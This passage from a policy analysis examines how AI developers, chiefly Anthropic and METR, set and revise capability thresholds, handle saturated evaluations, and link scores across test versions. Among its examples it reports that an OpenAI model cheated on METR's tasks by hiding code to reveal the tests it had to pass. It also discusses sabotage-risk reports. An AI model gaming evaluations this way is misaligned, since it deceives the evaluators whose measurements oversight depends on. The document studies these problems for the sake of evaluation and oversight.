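For each major risk, the EU Code requires a company to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, so the company must write a new threshold when a model reaches the top one. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the highest describes almost the same abilities as the Critical threshold that Astra met. If OpenAI puts Astra in that tier, it will need a fourth for any version it offers in the EU. The rule would not require OpenAI to justify the three it already has. It also leaves "measurable" open to interpretation, since OpenAI calls its cyber tiers measurable although their published descriptions contain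 no numbers.

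## What have AI developers done when an evaluation could no longer settle the question?

A model can do so well on an evaluation that the result no longer shows whether it has reached a capability threshold. The developer can then write a new test, rely on people's judgment, take the required precautions without waiting for an answer, or change the threshold. Anthropic has done all four. Its record is the easiest to follow because it logs every change to its policy and gives reasons for most of them.

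Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The table covers the versions that changed a threshold or the testing rules, with the reasons given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Change to testing | Change to thresholds | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Stopped naming tests; doubled the time between evaluations | Downgraded the autonomy threshold; added one for AI research | The best tests changed too often; the old autonomy level did not call for stronger safeguards |
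| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to write the next level's tests in advance | Split the AI research threshold in two; added one for state weapons programs | Thresholds do not come in neat levels |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Introduced regular Risk Reports | Recast the whole list and what follows from crossing a threshold | One developer cannot make the industry safe alone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | Defined "doubling" the pace of progress | Readers found the wording unclear |
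| 3.3, May 2026 | None | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | None | Ruled out steady or slowing progress as a way to meet the AI research threshold | The threshold is for the start of dramatic self-improvement |

Since version 2.0, Anthropic has been able to replace a test without changing the policy.

### The first year's tests

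The first policy committed Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months and named placeholder tasks for measuring how well they worked on their own. It also required a buffer, so that the tests would give warning while a model still had about a sixth of the effective compute of one that would reach the threshold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks without first changing the policy, which it considered ambiguous on that point. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best one. In one area, Anthropic could not tell from its tests whether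 the model was a safe distance from the threshold.

Anthropic replaced the tasks but nominally kept the same standard, work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It believed the new tasks assessed this better. In exam terms, it carried the standard over without equating the two sets. The longest tasks in that range take four times as long as the shortest, so both sets could fit the description and still differ a lot in difficulty. Giving the same model both sets would have shown how much they differed.

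Anthropic doubled the interval to six months because the three-month deadline had led its teams to test more often but less well. The revised policy also required a new assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. At the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic later used as its example of normal progress, fourfold growth takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would trigger the assessment. At twice that pace, it takes less than four months, so the compute limit would trigger it. The compute limit therefore made the longer interval less risky than it looks, provided Anthropic could estimate effective compute well.

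Anthropic also dropped the fixed buffer, which had set the evaluation cut a stated amount below the threshold, because it did not think the science of evaluation could support a precise figure. From then on, Anthropic had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold, and it also decided what was sufficient.

Version 2.0 also changed a standard. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without help would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic made this ability a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer believed that the ability, at the level it had first considered, was dangerous enough to require them. Re-justifying a standard requires a reason like this about the danger itself. To judge that reason, though, outsiders would also want to know how close Anthropic's models were to the old threshold at the time.

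### When the research tests ran out

The new threshold for AI research soon became hard to test as well. Version 2.1 split it into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic would then have to make an affirmative case that it had identified and reduced the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this level. It added that confidently ruling the level out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

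One of Anthropic's research tasks measures how many times faster a model can make a piece of code run. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations of the later model Claude Mythos Preview, the best speedups were 252 times for Opus 4.5, 190 for Opus 4.6 and 399 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 scored below its predecessor, although Anthropic treated it as clearly the more capable model. Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task in the set, and the summary describes the set as saturated.

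A speedup has no maximum, so the task could still have separated Mythos Preview from an even better model. But it had saturated in another sense, because the score got its meaning from comparison with the top human result. Once a model has passed that result, a higher speedup does not show how much closer the model is to doing a researcher's whole job.

Anthropic therefore relied more on judgment. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers, especially senior ones, and that the model's unusually large gains came from advances by human researchers. It was less confident in this view than it had been for any earlier model.

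Anthropic based its judgment partly on a survey of its own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The executive summary of METR's original review (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

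Later figures show that self-reports can differ greatly from the quantity a threshold is about. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on METR's study of the company in the autumn of 2026. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR estimated that the models themselves were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because if AI made half the steps in research 12 times faster and didn't change the rest, the whole process would be only about 1.8 times faster.

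A staff survey and a standard-setting panel both turn expert opinion into a decision, but licensing judges get training and a shared description to work from, and a separate board makes the decision. Anthropic's employees were judging their own tools, and the company would face extra duties if they found those tools too capable.

### Acting before the answer is known

Anthropic supplemented its judgment with reports on the risk of sabotage. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write one for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than that model. Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required much the same document. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 with the February announcement, so it met the threshold's main requirement while maintaining that the model had not reached the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it presented most of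 the evidence clearly.

OpenAI, by contrast, restricted work on Astra while it still could not rule out the Critical level. These precautions were tied to a named threshold, so outsiders could hold the company to that threshold's requirements.

The case for acting early depends on how the costs compare. Suppose that safeguards cost a developer one unit, and that releasing a dangerous model without them would cost society 20. The safeguards are then worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 20. That is the same as acting unless the developer is at least 95 percent confident that the model is below the threshold. A developer that counts only its own costs would wait much longer.

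If a company takes the precaution of classifying every new model as dangerous because it cannot show otherwise, the classification no longer distinguishes between its models, as happens with a saturated test. The company also has less reason to build a better test, because it already has the safeguards in place. Anthropic's approach has the opposite weakness. Readers of a sabotage report learn a good deal about the risk, but the company can keep reporting that the model has not crossed the threshold long after it has lost confidence in the tests.

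### The dispute over version 3.0

Two weeks after announcing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version dropped the entry-level threshold, which Anthropic had found hard to rule out, and its only threshold for automated research is replacing the whole research staff or dramatically speeding up progress.

The duty attached to it continued in another form. Version 3 has a separate threshold for AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results, and Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover this danger. Since the threshold requires only that sabotage be plausible, it is easier to reach than AI R&D-4. Anthropic changed both the test and the standard, arguably making the policy stricter about sabotage and looser about automated research. The company acknowledges that it may be sensible to add research thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

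The main argument over version 3.0 was about what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 divides that commitment into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

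Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would no longer be able to do frontier research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent.

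Critics of the change can point out that a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise on the grounds that stopping might soon become expensive. Regulators, employees or other developers may have relied on the promise in the meantime. Anthropic could answer, correctly, that it had always been free to revise the policy and had already done so three times, but this also means that the earlier commitment was weaker than it sounded.

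Anthropic's remaining promises are conditional. It will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors, if it has strong evidence that all those with such models can make a strong case for their safety. The most likely situation meets neither condition, because a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not promise to. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

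In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research organization, welcomes the Risk Reports and the public roadmap of safety goals as gains in transparency, though both still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice.

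The first point has held up fairly well. The blogger thezvi admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* that doubting the reports was a mistake, because the August 2026 report disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to publish.

Still, the difficulty of testing and the fear of competition support different parts of the rewrite. If nobody can say in advance which test will show that a model is dangerous, it makes sense to replace the list of tests with a reasoned case. But a company that uses a reasoned case to decide whether it has reached a threshold can still promise to stop when it does. Vague thresholds make that promise harder to keep, because the company would have to give up a lot based on its own uncertain judgment. Only the argument about competitors is a reason to drop the promise altogether, and it would apply just as well if the tests were perfect.

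### Rewriting the threshold

Version 3.0 described dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. On its updates page, it called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but in the changelog it said the revision involved "some substantive changes." No test changed, but if productivity had been the measure, staff who thought they were 12 times as productive would have put the company far over the threshold, whereas METR's estimate of the pace of progress was still just short of it.

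In version 3.4, Anthropic ruled on a harder case. Suppose that progress had been ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without AI, but AI tools brought it back up to ninefold. AI would then have doubled the pace, because one year would bring as much progress as two years without it (3 × 3 = 9), yet progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue, with AI making up for whatever was slowing progress. It said that the threshold was for the onset of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize."

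The reasoning is sound, but the threshold still depends on things unrelated to the models. If the slowdown in the example came from a shortage of chips and the shortage ended, the same AI tools could raise progress from ninefold to 81-fold a year. The company would then cross the threshold, progressing faster than it ever had, without its models having improved beforehand.

Version 3.3 revised the weapons threshold. The threshold Anthropic added in 2025 covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current threshold covers novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It applies if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

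The new wording is more specific and therefore easier to argue about, which Kane would count as an improvement in a performance standard. It also sets a different bar, so a model that saved such a team months of work but could not do what the specialist does could meet a standard based on substantial help and fail one based on substitution. Anthropic's published reason for the change is that the new wording better tracks "the threat model of concern," but this does not show that help short of substitution is safe.

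### Reaching a threshold without a test

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace.

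The evidence was now mainly estimates of the pace itself. METR, which saw the unredacted report, thought the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that Anthropic had put it at "less than a factor of 2," while METR calculated 1.97 from the private report's figures. Both descriptions are accurate, but a gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

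METR's larger study took 11 weeks. It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, so it matters less if any one test is saturated. Since October 2025, scores had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors are roughly symmetrical on a ratio scale, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is a little more than one in three. Under the cautious 95 percent rule, a developer would act at any estimate above about 1.5, whereas one that waited until it was 95 percent confident that the true figure was over the threshold of 2 would need an estimate of about 2.6.

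Anthropic's threshold compares progress with the fastest sustained rate achieved without significant help from AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with the period before October 2025. If AI had already contributed a good deal by then, METR's ratio would be too low by Anthropic's definition. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI explained the speedup in 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that publishing what drove the speedup would be commercially harmful and would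 show other developers how to go faster.

The estimate also depended on unreleased models, which raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With only the public models, thezvi notes, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its usual rate. The post also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

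Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days, by a different route. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compared successive versions of its prospectus. On November 2, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

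The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one that it observes. This is reasonable, since benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened, and a company that waits for them may learn of a doubling too late. However, a decision based on a forecast depends on the forecast's accuracy, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the evidence it kept private.

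The decision also exposed a gap in the policy's rule on mandatory outside review, which applies only if Anthropic concludes that a particular model crosses the research threshold. Anthropic has now concluded that the threshold is met, but maintains that its newest released model does not meet it. Read literally, the policy may still not require the review, although METR had already done much of one by invitation.

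UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was already considering another change to the policy, to preserve human control over how it develops new models. At the end of November, its chief executive announced a measure that does not depend on any test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and Anthropic's own steps toward them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

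The waiting period has no cut score that could go out of date, because it applies to every new frontier model whatever its scores. Its weak point is its length. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Anthropic adopted 14, which he said it might increase. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or roughly one every month or two. Two weeks would cover a quarter to a half of that gap, while 60 to 90 days would cover all of it.

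## Can scores on an old and a new AI evaluation be put on one scale?

When Anthropic replaced its first set of autonomy tasks, it could have run one model on both sets to measure how much harder the new tasks were. Exam boards can seldom give one person both an old and a new exam, and a candidate from five years ago who agreed to return would have learned some things and forgotten others. An AI model stays the same test-taker as long as nobody changes its weights, the numbers that training produces. An evaluator can run it on the old and new tests on the same day, as many times as they like, without fatigue affecting its scores.

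An evaluator can also keep some tasks in both versions. If it keeps enough of them, it can link the versions without rerunning old models, because it already has their answers. But kept tasks can leak into training data, and a task that every current model solves no longer helps to compare them. Old models are less useful for carrying over a cut that the strongest models are only now approaching, because the evaluator needs anchor models near that cut and most retired models are far below it.

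A retired model can serve as an anchor only if somebody can still run it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes re-testing possible but does not oblige the company to let outsiders do it. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so these models are the safest anchors, though they are seldom the most capable.

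### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-documented case of an evaluation that changed version. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes, not how long the model works. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

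METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^-(β × (ln h - ln t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is a slope that METR estimates for each model. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, which is about what METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6, has a 40 percent chance of success on a 24-hour task and reaches 80 percent only on tasks of about 71 minutes or less. Tasks count for less when they belong to a large family of similar tasks, so 16 related tasks together have the weight of four unrelated ones.

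The formula is the Rasch model with a slope added. The important difference is that a licensing program estimates difficulties from candidates' answers, whereas METR uses human times. In principle, METR can therefore put a new task on its scale once it has human times for that task, without an anchor.

The time tasks take people can serve as a common scale only if tasks that take equally long are about equally hard for models, and often they aren't. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, it would have solved only about 1 task in 64 in six out of six runs.

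Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked the assumption with item response theory, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He let the data determine how human time converts into difficulty for AI. The resulting curve is close to a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His version also predicted held-out data better than METR's. If a developer had set an evaluation cut at 10 minutes, a tiny gain in ability would carry a model far past it.

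The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate hardly changed in any version of the analysis, which is reassuring for forecasts, but an evaluation cut depends on the level of the horizons. When a cut is carried over to new tasks, the error would cancel out only if the testers for the new tasks were off by the same amount as the testers for the old ones.

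### From the first suite to Time Horizon 1.1

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a score was wrong or a model could easily cheat. The 102 unchanged tasks make up 45 percent of the new suite, well above the 20 percent that textbooks recommend for an anchor.

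However, they were not a miniature version of the whole suite. METR had added tasks partly to measure stronger models, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the top of the scale depends mainly on estimated times.

METR also ran old models on the new suite, but only 14 of the 33 it had measured before. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some needed different software to use tools, and some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. METR tested o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew those models. The table shows the models for which METR published results on both suites, in minutes.

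| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | -35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | -57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If a developer had set its evaluation cut at three hours on the first suite and kept that cut on the new suite, GPT-5 would have moved from below it to above it without any change to the model.

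The models in the table rank in the same order on both suites, so a conversion is at least possible. The five most recent ones gained 23 percent on average, which would move the cut from 180 minutes to about 221. Interpolating between the results for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 instead gives about 247. GPT-5 stays below both cuts, but is only 7 minutes below the lower one. The two estimates differ by more than 10 percent because five models are a very small sample. Running each model many times reduces the random error in its own score but not the difference between models, and a new model may be unlike all five.

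METR was also changing the software that runs the tests, much as an exam board might move from paper to computers. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes in the old software and 270 in the new, a drop of 7 percent. The new tasks then raised its score to 320, an increase of 19 percent. Two other models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old software.

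METR did not re-run the oldest models on the new suite. It combined their original values with the new ones without adjustment, which is identity equating. The two versions of GPT-4 had horizons at least a third shorter on the new suite, so the older models' horizons might well have been shorter too.

### What a scoring rule can do to the number

In March, METR (2026) removed a penalty from its curve fitting that had mistakenly made every slope a little too shallow. For a strong model, which solves most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length and so gives a longer horizon. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. METR had kept all the results and could recalculate the horizons, so its published series stayed comparable. A cut score that somebody else had copied from the old chart would have become up to 20 percent too lenient.

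In the same analysis, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so removing them makes it drop more steeply. In a Rasch-scored exam, more correct answers on the same form can never lower a candidate's score. METR also found that one common slope for all models, as in the Rasch model, best predicted results on held-out tasks. Using a common slope would remove some of this effect, but older results would have to change again.

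These choices matter most near the top of the scale. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the curve beyond the point where a strong model starts to fail. Fitting different reasonable curves changed the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for that horizon. METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) describes even its enlarged suite as "nearly saturated."

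METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. The model's time horizon depends heavily on how the evaluator scores attempts that involve cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Uncertainty range |
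|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the suite can measure |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Leaving the attempts out was not neutral, because it removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, which determine a strong model's horizon. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have solved the task without cheating.

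Cheating causes the same problem for linking as a leaked anchor question, because a newer model can get around a task that an older one had to solve. The evaluator needs to decide how to score cheating before running either version of the evaluation, and apply the same rule to every model.

### Leaked and faulty tasks

Because models learn from public text, an AI task can leak as soon as somebody publishes it. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, with a request not to train on them. METR (2026) compared horizons with and without these tasks, a check like the ones exam programs run on suspect anchors. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

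Nearly all of the drop came from tasks in RE-Bench, a small public set of machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimization problem. Whatever the reason for the drop, a few tasks could determine whether the model was above or below a cut of ten hours.

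Other benchmarks have had to throw out or repair many tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, was the standard test of coding ability until OpenAI dropped it in February 2026. An audit had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. A model that solved every problem without having seen any in training might therefore have scored only about 84 percent. A model that scored well above that could have done so by recognizing the problems, so passing a cut score set that high would have been doubtful evidence of coding skill.

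In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a second version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The new version addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, and the hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50, or 40 percent. Removing seven problems it had failed, with no other changes, would raise its score to 47 percent, while removing seven it had solved would lower its score to 30 percent.

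An evaluator can handle corrections of this kind more easily than a licensing board, which may find faulty questions years after it has issued the licenses. The evaluator can re-mark the old answers if it has only changed the answer key, and run the old models again if it has rewritten a problem.

### When the new tasks are a different kind of work

Models passed the top of METR's scale soon after the June result. METR had warned on its time horizons page since May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. On November 20, it published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are "getting harder to measure." Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that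 take a person about a working week.

A developer could link a cut of 10 hours to such a suite by running models on both versions. This wouldn't work for a cut of 30 hours, because the older suite doesn't measure performance at that length. The developer would have to rely on the human times instead, which are hardest to collect for the longest tasks.

The update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

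The redesigned bar exam has the same problem. A model with a time horizon of a week on tasks a computer can check may still be poor at choosing what to research, and converting scores from the old scale won't show this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that time horizons can differ by a large factor between kinds of work. If the capability threshold is about replacing researchers, the newer tasks are closer to what it describes, and a developer that adopts them should set a new cut score instead of converting the old one.

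### The same model with different software

A model used as an anchor has to take both tests under the same conditions. Much of the difference in conditions comes from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and keeps track of what it has done. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness specially adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7 percent with a neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

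A safety evaluation is meant to find out what a model can do with good tools, so the higher figure is the relevant one, while a comparison between models needs the same harness for all of them. If an evaluator links two versions of a test through an old model that it ran with a poor harness on the old version and a good one on the new, the new version will look easier than it is. The converted cut score will then be too high, and a model could have the capability the threshold is meant to detect and still score below the cut.

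### Indexes that combine many benchmarks

Epoch's Capabilities Index does not depend on any one test. The original version treated each benchmark somewhat like a single exam question, with a difficulty and a slope, and estimated each model's capability from whichever benchmarks it had been run on. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but the slope is fitted for each benchmark rather than each model.

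Two models that have never taken the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks the two took. The scale can therefore continue as new benchmarks are added and saturated ones are dropped, as in an exam program with many overlapping forms.

The drawback is that every score depends on all the others. Suppose new results show that one benchmark is 0.2 logits easier than Epoch had estimated. A model that has taken this benchmark and four others, all equally informative, will lose about 0.04 logits, even though nobody has retested it. Epoch put o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, at 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian method, and a change of method can also move scores. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows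 direct comparisons between models.

Shifts this small won't matter for most purposes, but they can matter for a threshold about the pace of progress, such as Anthropic's. If a new edition of the index behind METR's estimate had spread recent models' scores 6 percent further apart and left earlier models' scores unchanged, the estimate would have been 2.01 instead of 1.9, which is over the threshold. A developer would have to calculate progress in both periods from the same edition and check the result against a different edition.

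Some people also use the index to predict time horizons. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that, among the models METR has measured, every five points on Epoch's index went with a doubling of the 80 percent horizon. By this rule, the change in o1's score would alter its predicted horizon by about 6 percent. These are only predictions, and the rule was fitted on models whose horizons METR could measure, while people want to use it for models whose horizons METR can't measure.

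Naam compared the rule of thumb's results with what OpenAI and Google report about their own work. Models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. The rule of thumb gives lengths 33 times greater for OpenAI and 41 times greater for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert on the project might be up to ten times faster. His OpenAI figure also depends on how he corrected for vague or impossible requests. Even so, a developer would be relying on two weak inferences if it used the index to place a model on METR's scale and then treated the result as a measure of work in its own laboratory.

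The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines scores on a set of evaluations, much as a school average combines grades. The company changes the set from version to version, and moved to version 4.3 in September 2026. Suppose a model scores 90, 80, 60 and 30 on four evaluations, for an average of 65. If the next version replaces the first evaluation with a harder one on which the model scores 20, its average drops to 47.5. A developer with a cut of 60 would see its model go from above the cut to well below it. Readers can compare scores from different versions only if the same models have taken both, and even then the result is a concordance between two different mixtures of skills.

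### Using a model as the cut

Under G42's framework, a developer can change tests without converting scores. A model is presumed safe if it scores below a reference model already judged safe. Since the cut score is whatever the reference model scores, the developer can replace the test and run both models on the new one. This avoids most of the difficulties in this section, as long as the developer can still run the reference model and uses an equally good harness for both.

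The rule is also reasonable, because if people have used a model for a year without disaster, a model that is weaker in every relevant way is unlikely to add much danger. But a model can score lower without being weaker in every relevant way. Under METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours, while Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, has one of almost 12. If Opus 4.6 were the reference, Sol would be presumed safe. But if METR had left out the attempts in which Sol cheated, Sol's horizon would have been about six times that of Opus 4.6.

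Opus 4.6 scored below its less capable predecessor on Anthropic's code-speedup task, so G42's rule, applied to that task alone, would also have cleared Opus 4.6 based on its predecessor.

Chance can also make a more capable model score lower. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the reference model solves 40 percent of them on average while the new model would solve 45 percent. If the results vary as they would over independent tries, the new model will score below the reference about one time in four. Requiring the new model to score at least 12 points below the reference would help, because a model as capable as the reference would then be cleared only about 5 percent of the time.

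The margin matters more if a model that passes this way can become the next reference. Some models that pass will be stronger than the reference but have scored low by chance, so the standard would gradually rise, as it does when a licensing board adopts only the panel recommendations it likes. G42 could prevent that by using only fully evaluated models as references. It would also need several evaluations for each danger, with the new model scoring below the reference on all of them, because a model that is worse at coding in general may still be better at finding security flaws.

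The presumption applies in only one direction. A model that scores above the reference may still be safe, but the developer has to find out by other means whether it is.

### Which links can carry an evaluation cut

No pair of AI evaluations described here fully meets the requirements of equating, but some come close enough for a developer to carry over its cut score with a margin.

| Link | What it rests on | Use for an evaluation cut |
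|---|---|---|
| METR's first suite to Time Horizon 1.1 | Old models run on both, and 102 unchanged tasks | Yes, with a margin, from about one hour to five |
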